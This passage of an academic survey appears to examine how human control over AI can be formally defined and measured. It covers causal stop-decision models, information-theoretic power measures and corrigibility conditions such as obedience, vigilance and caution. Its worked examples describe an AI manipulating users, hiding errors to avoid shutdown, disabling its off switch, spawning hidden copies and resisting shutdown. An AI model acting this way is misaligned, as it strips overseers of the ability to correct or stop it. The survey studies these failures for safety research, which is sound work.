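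Modellers of large systems also have to work in pieces. Benthall and Lujan define how to join two models through the variables they share, which they call the bridge. Each bridge variable is an open root in one model, and the other model supplies its value. In one of their examples, a consumer's spending this year affects next year through the money left over. If people also get used to spending, this year's spending affects next year's satisfaction in a second way, and the bridge has to include both the money left over and the past spending. If the bridge and what the agent knows at the later stage meet a condition based on d-separation, splitting the model also makes it faster to search over policies. With 1,000 possible policies in each of two stages and 10 values of the bridge, a search that solves the later stage first takes about 11,000 steps instead of a million.

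Their framework has only one agent so far and doesn't deal with human control. Applying it to control reveals a problem that can arise when separate models are joined. Suppose one team models how the AI responds to the human, and finds that H changes both P and C. A second team models the servers, and finds that P and C determine whether anything runs. Each team can report that its part works as it should, yet in the joined model something always runs, because the changes in P and C cancel. This couldn't happen if the bridge between the models were a single variable with two values, since any change would take it to its only other value. If the bridge has more variables or values, someone has to test the joined model.

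### Requiring the same verdict in every plausible model

Available data usually fit many causal graphs, as Johnston and colleagues point out, and those graphs can imply different effects for the same intervention. One cautious response is to list every model that seems plausible and conclude that a human controls an outcome only if the test is met in all of them. H and Y must stand for the same things in every model, or there must be a way to translate each model's variables into a common H and Y.

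Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI has a hidden job in the cloud. A decision to stop raises the chance that the run ends by 0.9 if there is no hidden job, and has no effect if there is one. Halpern and Hitchcock mention that one can assign probabilities to causal models, which here gives an expected effect of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Under the stricter rule, the verdict is still no control, because the decision has no effect in one plausible model. A company comparing two products may prefer the average, but it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, since every attempt to stop the run will fail if the hidden job exists.

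The drawback of the strict rule is that it quickly stops giving positive verdicts. Adding a model to the set can only remove them, so a critic with enough imagination can defeat any claim of control. Ten doubtful arrows give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs, before anyone has chosen functions for them. (If every doubtful route can only keep the run going, it is enough to check the graph that contains them all.) Somebody also has to decide which models are plausible, which brings back the judgment that the rule was meant to avoid, and the set will still omit any route that nobody has thought of.

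A negative verdict under this rule is still useful because the developer can see which models led to it. If humans lack control only in the models with a hidden cloud job, the developer can revoke the AI's cloud credentials and cancel anything it has scheduled, which makes those models implausible.

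## How can the amount of human control be measured?

Suppose two AI systems follow their operators' decisions except when the stop mechanism fails, which happens in 10 per cent of runs for one and 60 per cent for the other. In both systems, the outcome depends on the operator's decision in some contexts but not all. The yes-or-no tests therefore give both systems the same result, and a developer using them wouldn't see that control was shrinking from one version to the next.

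The simplest measure is the average effect of deciding to stop, which is 0.9 for the first system and 0.4 for the second. When the outcome is a quantity, this measure usually compares the mean outcome under the two decisions. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) point out in *Quantifying Causal Influences* that this misses every other change in the distribution. For example, suppose an AI trader always earns $50 if the human chooses "cautious", and earns either nothing or $100 with equal probability if the human chooses "bold". The average effect is zero, although the human's decision determines whether there is any risk.

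Janzing and colleagues also reject the average effect as a general measure because it can miss influence that another variable masks, as it does with the coin-tossing AI.

### Cutting the wire

Janzing and colleagues propose to treat each arrow in a causal graph as a wire and ask how much would change if someone cut it. The loose end still needs an input, so they feed it random values with the same frequencies as the original variable. If an operator stops one run in five, the system behind the cut wire receives "stop" at random one time in five, whatever the operator decides. The strength of the arrow is the distance between the probabilities before and after the cut, measured by relative entropy. If H is the only cause of Y in the model, this is

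$$\sum_{h,y} P(h,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h,y)}{P(h)\,P(y)}.$$

Suppose the stop mechanism never fails, the AI obeys, and the operator stops half of all runs. Before the cut, only two combinations of choice and outcome occur, each with probability 1/2. Either the operator chooses to stop and the run ends, or the operator chooses to continue and the run continues. After the cut, all four combinations have probability 1/4. The cut halves the probability of the two combinations that actually occur, so the strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

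In this simple case the measure equals the mutual information between H and Y, which is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the decision. If the button fails 10 per cent of the time and the operator presses it in one run in five, the measure is 0.68 − 0.09 = 0.59 bits. If the operator presses it in only one run in a hundred, the measure falls to 0.07 bits, although the button works as well as before.

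With more variables, cutting a wire can reveal influence that doesn't appear in the record. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the operator's decision disagrees with a sensor, and the operator always copies the sensor, which favours stopping half the time. The alarm never sounds, so the record contains no evidence that the decision affects it. Cutting the wire from the decision to the alarm would make the alarm sound half the time, which gives the arrow a strength of 1 bit. The opposite happens with the operator who watches a progress bar, where there is a strong correlation but no wire to cut.

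The result still depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the operator stops half of all runs of the coin-tossing AI. The human's decision has a strength of 0.76 bits if the AI's private coin is a variable in the graph, but zero if the coin is left in the background noise.

Measuring each wire separately can also underestimate human control. Janzing and colleagues describe a message sent as several identical copies, with the receiver going by the majority. If a decision about whether to stop travels along three wires in this way, cutting any one of them changes nothing, so each has a strength of zero. But the three together have a strength of 1 bit if stopping and not stopping are equally common. We therefore have to intervene on the wires jointly, as with three overseers who vote.

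### Two conditions for perfect control

Janzing and colleagues connect their measure to a definition of perfect control by Touchette and Lloyd, who study control systems with information theory. Given whatever the controller can observe, X perfectly controls Y if two conditions hold:

- No variation remains: once X is set, Y is certain.
- Every output is reachable: for each value of Y, some setting of X produces it.

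An obedient AI with an unreliable stop mechanism violates the first condition. An AI that always continues meets the first condition but violates the second, because no decision ends the run. The AI that treats "undo" as "pause" also meets only the first. The coin-tossing AI would meet both conditions if its stop mechanism never failed and the operator could see the coin before deciding.

Mutual information combines the two conditions into one measure of the amount of control. In the calculation above, 0.68 bits is the variety of outcomes and 0.09 bits is the variation that the operator's decision leaves unexplained. The measure rises with variety and falls with unexplained variation. But an AI that inverted every instruction would count as perfectly controlled, since the conditions don't require the operator to know which decision produces which outcome.

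### Empowerment

The emergency stop that nobody has ever pressed has a mutual information of zero with the outcome, because the decision never varies. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids this by considering what a person could do. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent's sensors later register, or the most mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

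$$\max_{P(h)} I(H;Y).$$

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment counts potential actions, not actual ones. Janzing and colleagues likewise describe mutual information as factual influence and capacity as potential influence. They prefer the factual measure because the effects of rare actions are hard to estimate from sparse data. For an emergency stop, however, the rare action is the one that matters, so capacity seems the better choice despite the difficulty of estimating it.

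Under "obey" with a 10 per cent failure rate, the capacity is

$$\log_2\!\left(1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^{\,0.1/0.9}\right) \approx 0.76 \text{ bits}.$$

An operator would reach this figure by stopping about 46 per cent of runs at random, but no one has to behave this way. The introductory paper *Empowerment* (2013) notes that the probabilities that achieve the capacity differ from those that describe how an agent acts.

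"Invert" also has a capacity of 0.76 bits, because swapping the labels on the inputs doesn't change how much information gets through. So capacity is the same whether the AI follows the human's instructions or reverses them all. The average effect at least differs in sign between the two cases.

Capacity is more useful when there are several options. If an operator can tell an AI to continue, pause or undo its work, and the AI obeys all three commands, the capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the AI treats "undo" as "pause", the capacity drops to 1 bit, a partial loss that counterfactual dependence does not reveal. Other losses may not lower the capacity because it depends on the operator's sensors. If an AI responds to "stop" by starting a hidden copy of itself, and the operator's console shows only the main process, the measured capacity stays high.

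Capacity also counts influence over things that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose an interface with broad but pointless influence instead of one that lets people attain every goal they might have. For example, a console with 1,000 colour schemes and no stop button has a capacity of about 10 bits, while a perfect stop button has 1 bit.

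### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, consider many goals a person might have and measure how likely the person would be to attain each one if they tried. This resembles intervening on the person's goal, once for each possible goal. It therefore avoids overrating the control of people who have learned to want little.

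In the 2026 version by Heitzig and Potham, a goal g is a set of states of the world. The person's capability to attain g from state s is

$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state. The expectation assumes that the person acts as someone pursuing g would, while the AI follows its own policy without knowing g. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.99³, or about 0.97.

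The person's power combines the capabilities for all goals:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. Apart from technical conditions, they require that:

- only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to;
- power rises whenever any capability rises;
- adding an unattainable goal changes nothing;
- moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power;
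- delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power;
- power over two unrelated parts of the world adds up.

They prove that only the formula above satisfies these axioms, up to the choice of unit. Their axioms for C allow more than one form, and they say they chose the simplest that fits.

The fourth axiom expresses a preference for reliability and requires ζ to be above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 for symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If one outcome happens whatever the person does, their power is 0. If each outcome happens at random with probability 1/k, we can think of nature as having all the power, and with ζ = 2 the person's power is −log₂ k.

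### The stop decision in bits

Take two goals for the stop example, that the run ends and that it continues, and ignore discounting. Under "obey", the person's capabilities for these goals are 0.9 and 1. With ζ = 2, their power is

$$\log_2(0.9^2 + 1^2) = \log_2 1.81 \approx 0.86 \text{ bits}.$$

If the AI always continues, only one goal is attainable and the power is log₂ 1 = 0. Under "invert", a person who knows about the inversion still has 0.86 bits, but one who doesn't know never gets the run to end, and gets it to continue only when the stop mechanism fails. Their power is log₂(0² + 0.1²), or about −6.6 bits.

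| AI's policy | Average effect of "stop" | Capacity (bits) | Goal-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Invert, and the human knows | −0.9 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Invert, and the human doesn't know | −0.9 | 0.76 | −6.6 |
| Toss an unseen coin | 0 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show an odd consequence of favouring reliability. An AI that ends runs at random leaves the person with less power than one that never ends them, although the person's decision makes no difference to the odds in either case. The second AI scores higher because it reliably satisfies anyone who wants the run to continue, so the measure captures more than the influence of the person's decision.

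Power can be negative here because neither goal is attained at the start, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume. If every capability is zero, power falls to minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 version prevents this by requiring that every state, including the present one, belongs to some goal. Adding one such goal raises each sum by 1. The scores are then 1.49 bits for "obey", 1 bit for "always continue", and about 0.01 bits for the unnoticed inversion.

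Ruiz-Serra and colleagues relate goal attainment to capacity through a third quantity, "goal revelation", which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. Capacity is always at least as large as goal revelation, and high enough power guarantees a certain amount of goal revelation. The reverse guarantees do not hold. For example, an unnoticed inversion reveals as much about the person's goal as obedience does, because an observer who knows the policy can work backwards from the wrong outcome. In simulations of random one-step environments, the three quantities were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. High capacity is therefore weak evidence that people can get what they want.

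### What an AI that maximises human power would do

Heitzig and Potham propose the measure both as an objective for AI systems and as a way to assess them. The AI would favour actions that increase long-term human power, without guessing what anyone wants. When several people are involved, the objective gives extra weight to those with the least power. Under one setting, nothing the AI gives to someone who already has a binary choice can make up for taking away another person's last binary choice.

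One test of the idea used a small gridworld, where a simulated human stood behind a locked door and might want to reach any open cell. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without a specified goal, but the test covered only one simulated human in a tiny environment.

Their other results come from mathematical examples. In one, the AI can do task A, do task B, or offer two buttons. If it labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a fully rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power. If it simply does A, the person has 0 bits. If the buttons work but have no labels, the person has to guess and gets the task they want with probability 1/2, which gives log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. The unlabelled buttons have a capacity of 1 bit, but the goal-based measure ranks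 them below having no choice. An AI maximising this measure therefore has a reason to tell people what their decisions will do.

It also has a reason to limit the number of options, because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham model a person whose reliability depends on a parameter β and find that the best number of options is about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19, whereas an AI maximising capacity would keep adding options.

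Mistakes are also a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99. If the AI acts on the first command, the person's capability to get the task they want is 0.891. The AI asks for confirmation once and then obeys, because asking once raises this capability to 0.964, while asking twice raises it only to 0.958. The extra delay and mistaken refusals from a second check outweigh its benefit.

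The same objective can lead an AI to disable its own off switch. In another example, the AI decides whether to enable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually enables the pause button, but also disables that if it expects people to press it too often. For a person who has 100 bits of power with the AI running and 90 without it, too often means more than about one time in eleven.

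Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase total human power. But the AI calculates that total using its own model of the world, and people need a stop button partly in case that model is wrong. Heitzig and Potham also suggest making the AI plan as if it might break down or start minimising human power at any step. They intend this to make people less dependent on the AI, and it might also give the AI a reason to keep the destroy button.

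Deceiving people can also help the AI achieve its objective. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people each choose whether to cooperate, and each person's best choice is the opposite of the other's. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other with certainty. The AI's objective is higher for the more equal result, so the AI leads each person to believe falsely that the other will defect, and both cooperate.

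### Which goals, which people and which model

The axioms treat all goals alike, so the result depends on how the modeller divides them up. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this can distort the measure, since some goals come in many more variations than others. For example, if an AI never stops but lets its user choose among ten formats for its final report, and we count continuing the run and producing each format as a separate goal, the user has log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits of power. An obedient AI with only one format gives its user 0.86 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose a separate list. But the ten formats would still count as ten goals if the model represented them as different states, so the result would still depend on which variables the modeller chose.

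An AI can also increase the measure by opening up options nobody asked for, including harmful ones. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. The pill adds an attainable goal, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For a person who can attain the equivalent of 100 goals, the AI provides the pill only if it estimates that the chance of their taking it at any step is below about one in a million. This discourages the AI from providing the most harmful options, but only if it predicts people's behaviour very accurately. Heitzig and Potham mention weighting goals by what the AI learns about a person instead of treating them equally. Pointless options would then count for less, but the AI could again misjudge what the person wants.

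Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise a simulated user's empowerment in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. The researchers used the mutual information under the user's actual behaviour, which they call effective empowerment, instead of the maximum over possible behaviours. The assistants could move boxes, and moving a box to open the user's path might block the bystander's. In 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and in the same layouts the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would at least count the bystander's loss, provided the modeller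 included the bystander.

The measure depends most heavily on the model of human behaviour. The difference between 0.86 and −6.6 bits under "invert" comes entirely from an assumption about what the person knows. An AI that overestimates its users' understanding would judge a confusing interface empowering. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" based on convenient but inaccurate models, and call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach. Capacity is calculated without such a model, so it is the same whether or not the person knows what the buttons do.

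## What does obedience to a human stop decision guarantee?

Capacity and goal-based power measure how much a person can bring about, while Carey and Everitt ask more narrowly when the power to stop an AI keeps people from harm. Obedience requires the system to shut down with probability one when the human's decision is set to "stop". An obedient AI can still do harm if it talks people out of stopping it, or if it first makes sure that stopping it would be even worse. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions, vigilance and caution, and prove that a system meeting all three has non-negative expected utility for the human.

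Carey and Everitt present the three conditions as a variant of corrigibility, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it even when it builds new systems. Carey and Everitt make this precise for the simplest case, a single request to stop.

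### The shutdown problem

A shutdown problem is a structural causal influence model containing the chain

$$A_1 \to H \to A_2 \to Y \to U.$$

The AI first acts (A₁). The human then either requests shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1), and the AI acts again. The system then shuts down (Y = 0) or keeps running, and it counts as shut down only if all agents it has created have stopped too. U is the human's utility, where 0 is neutral. The model can contain other variables and arrows. A long interaction can be treated as a series of such problems, in which A₁ stands for everything the AI did before the request.

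The main example is again the chatbot trained to keep its user talking. Let L = 1 if the user values the conversation and L = 0 if not, each with probability one half. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1), then whether to carry on. A user who hasn't been manipulated asks for what they want, and a manipulated user asks for the opposite:

$$H = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } M = 0,\\ 1 - L & \text{if } M = 1, \end{cases} \qquad U = Y\,(2L - 1).$$

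Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to a user who values it and −1 to a user who doesn't, and ending it is worth 0.

| Chatbot's policy | Obedient? | User vigilant? | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | Yes | Yes | ½ |
| Don't manipulate, invert | No | Yes | −½ |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | −½ |
| Manipulate, invert | No | Yes | ½ |

### Vigilance and caution

A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever the AI's policy would leave them worse off than shutdown would, given what they know. If x is the information the human has when deciding, the condition is

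$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid x] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{Y=0} \mid x] \;\Longrightarrow\; H = 0.$$

The human may also ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, so someone who always does so is vigilant without knowing anything. An AI "ensures vigilance" if the human is vigilant with probability one under its policy. Caution requires that shutting the system down does no harm on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{Y=0}] \geq 0.$$

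Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. If any of the three conditions is missing, the human can be harmed.

Without obedience, the chatbot can leave its users alone and do the opposite of what they ask, for an expected utility of −½. If it instead ignores requests and keeps talking to everyone when three quarters of users want to stop, the expected utility is also ¼ − ¾ = −½. A 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites, reports that incomplete tasks lead some frontier language models to resist shutdown.

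Without vigilance, the chatbot can manipulate its users and then obey them. Users who would otherwise have wanted to stop ask it to continue, and it does. An intervention on H can't reveal this problem, but vigilance covers it because it concerns the requests people actually make under the AI's policy.

Without caution, people can be left worse off even if the AI is obedient and the operator is vigilant. Suppose an AI runs an electricity network and has dismantled the manual backup. Letting it run gives people a utility of −2, but shutting it down would cause a blackout, with a utility of −10. A fully informed operator is therefore vigilant in letting it run, and the AI would obey an instruction to shut down. The expected utility is still −2, because dismantling the backup made shutdown the worse option. If the AI had left the backup in place, the operator could have shut it down with no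 loss of utility.

One surprising entry in the table is that a user whom the chatbot manipulates and then disobeys still counts as vigilant. This is because the definition of vigilance takes into account what the chatbot will do. The chatbot ends every unwanted conversation anyway, so no user is worse off than under shutdown. Manipulation therefore doesn't always cause a failure of vigilance, and vigilance can also fail without manipulation, for example when an operator is asleep.

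### Why the three conditions prevent harm

The proof compares the AI's policy with shutdown for each piece of information the human might have.

1. Suppose that for some information x, the AI's policy is worse for the human than shutdown.
2. The human is vigilant, so given x they request shutdown.
3. The AI is obedient, so it shuts down. (Obedience is an average over all situations, but an average of probabilities can equal one only if each of them does.)
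4. If the system has already shut down, an intervention that shuts it down changes nothing. The policy is then exactly as good as shutdown, which contradicts step 1.
5. So for every x, the policy is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over x gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \geq \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{Y=0}]$, and by caution the right-hand side is at least 0.

Step 3 involves only requests that people actually make, so the proof still holds for a "weakly" shutdown instructable policy, which is one that is obedient on distribution and meets the other two conditions.

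The guarantee is modest, since an AI that shuts down in every run satisfies it, provided that shutting down does no harm. Caution also only has to hold on average across runs, so stopping a cautious AI can still be disastrous in some runs if it is beneficial enough in others.

The conditions also allow some deception. Suppose one run in five goes wrong, and a good run is worth 1, a bad run −2 and a stopped run 0. If the AI reports its mistakes, the human stops the bad runs and the expected utility is 0.8. If it hides them, the human can't tell the runs apart, and letting them all continue is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. This is better than shutdown, so the human is vigilant even though they never request a shutdown. The AI meets all three conditions even though it has hidden information that would have led the human to stop it. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance cannot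 use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. That seems too strong. The conditions only rule out avoiding shutdown in these ways when it leaves the human worse off on average, given what they know. If a bad run were worth −5 instead of −2, letting every run continue would be worth −0.2, and a human who did so would no longer be vigilant.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge other kinds of permitted manipulation. A vigilant human would let an AI continue as long as its total effect was positive, so an AI that cures cancer might also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. It might also manipulate people into being vigilant.

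Soares and colleagues' criteria are partly about intentions, since they forbid a system to *attempt* to manipulate anyone. Carey and Everitt define their conditions by behaviour, which is easier to test because nobody has to look inside the system. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) relies on motive instead and proposes an agent whose only goal is the human's power to correct it. In one example, a person tells such an agent to draw cats. The drawings don't serve its goal, but it obeys because ignoring even one order would weaken the person's power to correct it. A motive like this could apply to situations that no test has covered, but it is harder to verify than behaviour.

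### Stopping without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore consider a second property, "shutdown alignment", in which the AI itself recognises when it should stop. Whenever its policy would be worse for the human than shutdown, given what the human knows, it must shut down with probability one:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid x] < \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{Y=0} \mid x] \;\Longrightarrow\; P_\pi(Y=0 \mid x) = 1.$$

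This means never doing worse than shutdown, since the system has certainly shut down. Steps 1 to 4 of the proof show that every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. Shutdown alignment and caution together guarantee non-negative expected utility.

A system can be shutdown aligned without being obedient. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts disobeys every request, but its manipulation has already reversed those requests, so it ends only the unwanted conversations.

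Carey and Everitt give four conditions under which a shutdown aligned AI must also be weakly shutdown instructable. The AI doesn't always shut down, its second action determines whether it shuts down, it is cautious, and it is uncertain about the human's values. Uncertainty means that if people ever request shutdown or fail to be vigilant, the AI can never rule out that shutdown is better. An AI that can't discover what people want in any other way has to let them tell it and then act on what they say. If manipulation randomized the chatbot users' requests instead of reversing them, the manipulative chatbot would learn nothing from the requests and could remain aligned only by ending every conversation.

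As written, the uncertainty condition compares shutdown with the results of the AI's own policy. But an AI that stops on request can't do worse than shutdown when it is asked to stop, so the condition makes sense only if it is read as comparing stopping with continuing.

### If the human changes their mind

The manipulative chatbot serves the values its users have now. Non-obstruction, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2020, requires that if those values changed in any of a given set of ways, the human would do at least as well as under shutdown.

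The chatbot fails this test if its user comes to care only about being obeyed, so shutdown alignment doesn't imply non-obstruction.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every context where they were vigilant before. It can affect both the human's utility and their rule for making requests.

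One direction follows from the earlier proof. A new request rule doesn't affect obedience, because do(H=0) overrides the rule. A new utility function doesn't affect it either, because utility comes after shutdown in the chain. Vigilance still holds by assumption, so by steps 1 to 5 the human still does at least as well as under shutdown.

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt show that any lapse would be disastrous for some possible human. Take the earlier AI that obeys but has a stop mechanism that fails one time in ten. Imagine someone who requests shutdown in half of all runs, gains 1 from each run they let continue, and loses K whenever a stop fails. Their expected utility is

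$$0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0.1 \times K = 0.5 - 0.05K,$$

which is negative if K is above 10, whereas shutdown would give them 0. If stops failed one time in a million, the same argument would work with a K above a million. This is why the definition demands a probability of exactly one. It also means that the theorem considers people with arbitrarily large losses, so an AI that occasionally fails might still be non-obstructive for everyone it will realistically meet.

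The theorem covers only changes that preserve vigilance, so it doesn't apply in common cases such as an operator becoming tired and no longer paying attention. Non-obstruction doesn't require caution either. The AI that dismantled the backup counts as non-obstructive because people are better off with it running than with a blackout.

### Four algorithms

Carey and Everitt use their definitions to compare three earlier algorithms and one of their own. The first, utility indifference, raises the AI's reward for shutting down to match the reward it expects from carrying on. If the AI expects 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, the designer adds 8 to the reward for shutting down. The AI then has no reason to seek or avoid a shutdown request, so its first action maximises its normal reward as if no request could arrive.

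This makes the AI weakly shutdown instructable under four assumptions:

- Any AI that plans as if no request will come leaves the human vigilant.
- Whatever such an AI does first, it can still obey the requests it receives.
- Every possible request has some chance of occurring.
- Shutting down does no harm on average, whatever the policy.

The second assumption is easy to violate. An AI that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to make sure the agents it creates can be stopped, or to maintain equipment it would use only during shutdown.

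Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces these expectations with interventions. The AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[R^S \mid do(H=0)],$$

where $R^N$ is its normal reward and $R^S$ penalises it for failing to shut down. It can't gain by making either request more likely, but it has to prepare for both. It therefore avoids creating agents that won't stop, provided that an obedient policy exists. With a large enough penalty it is fully shutdown instructable, as long as being indifferent also makes it cautious and leads it to ensure vigilance.

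In Carey and Everitt's proof, if some policy disobeys one request in a thousand, the penalty must be more than two thousand times the highest normal reward the AI can expect.

Neither kind of indifference prevents manipulation as a side effect. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the AI receives a small extra reward for manipulating its user, and half of the manipulated users who want to stop fail to ask. The AI would manipulate them even if this had no effect on their requests. Suppose that half of all users want to continue, and that a conversation is worth 1 if the user wants it and −3 if not. The expected utility is then ½ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = −¼, although the AI obeys every request it receives. Like other path-specific objectives, indifference also gives the AI no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

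Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) instead has the AI maximise the human's utility while learning what that utility is. Its best-known application to shutdown is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to allow or stop the action. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, and the human knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of 1. Waiting has an expected value of ½ × 10 = 5, because the human stops the action if it is worth −8, so the AI waits. Overman and Bayati explain that the AI waits because it is uncertain about its own utility function and treats the human's decision as evidence about it.

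This deference disappears when the AI is confident and the human is fallible. If the AI is 90 per cent sure the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 − 0.8 = 8.2. Waiting for a human who decides wrongly one time in ten is worth 8.1 − 0.08 = 8.02, so the AI acts. Smitha Milli and colleagues, whose result Clark summarises, conclude that blind obedience isn't optimal for an AI with a good model of an imperfectly rational person.

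Carey and Everitt show that CIRL is shutdown aligned if the AI knows the human's values and everything the human knows, can control its own shutdown, and never receives an unnecessary request. But in their other theorem, an aligned AI becomes instructable because it is uncertain about the human's values, so the two results can't be combined to show that CIRL is instructable, except in trivial cases.

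They also describe a CIRL system that manipulates people for their own good. A user wants one of two topics or wants to stop, each with probability one third. The right topic is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0, so leaving the user alone and obeying has an expected value of ⅔. Suppose manipulation adds ½ to the value of any conversation but shifts every request to the next option on the list. An AI that knows this can manipulate the user and undo the shift, which raises the expected value to ⅔ × 1.5 = 1. If requests actually shift by two places, the AI always chooses the wrong option and the expected value is −⅓. The AI will manipulate the user if it is more than 75 per cent confident that requests shift by one place rather than two.

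Carey and Everitt's algorithm, constrained optimisation, lets the AI maximise any reward, but only with policies that meet all three conditions. If such a policy exists, the one the algorithm selects is shutdown instructable by definition.

### The human's true utility

The constraints for vigilance and caution both refer to U, the human's true utility function. A developer who could write down U could tell the AI to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility was meant to protect people when the AI's utility function is wrong, so a method that requires the right one seems to defeat that purpose.

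Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and agree that an algorithm with U as an input isn't a satisfactory solution. They answer that their definitions give other methods a precise target. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, the AI could learn to explain the consequences of its plans, and the overseer could use interpretability tools to look for lies. These methods might help people stay vigilant. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution without a full account of human values. Obedience doesn't refer to U, but someone still has to define shutdown for a system that runs a power network or has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt add that instructability would help with non-obstruction even if U were known.

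This reply is reasonable, but it means the paper offers a standard for judging algorithms rather than an algorithm. Nobody has shown that debate or interpretability can ensure vigilance with probability one. In the later thesis, Carey writes that the field still needs a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and especially of how to give an AI the incentive to tell its overseer everything they need to know. Vigilance permits unnecessary stop requests, so a partial remedy is for overseers to stop the system whenever they are in doubt. They can then be vigilant without knowing U, with only a rough idea of what is at stake, but they lose some useful runs.

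Heitzig and Potham argue that corrigibility emerges from their power-based objective and needn't be imposed separately. The objective doesn't refer to the human's actual goals, though the AI still needs a model of how people with a given goal would behave.

### Later work on corrigibility

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the same objection to Carey and Everitt's approach and proposes an AI with five separate utilities. In order of priority, these reward it for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The utilities' weights are far enough apart that the AI always loses more by failing to defer than it could gain from the other four. Nayebi proves that the AI always waits for the human's decision in an off-switch game where the human and the AI each see only part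 of the situation.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible AI can do harm if its overseer never stops it, and a beneficial AI can be incorrigible, like the chatbot that manipulates and inverts. To show that the five utilities benefit people, Nayebi also assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. These assumptions depend on the human's utility, although the AI no longer needs that utility to be corrigible. They also make the human, rather than the AI, responsible for vigilance. An AI that says nothing gets the maximum truthfulness utility, so that utility doesn't ensure that the human learns what they need to know.

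Garber and colleagues (2025) found that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown. Giving the human more information can make an AI that only maximises expected reward less willing to defer to the human. Nayebi's AI avoids this because its reward for deferring doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

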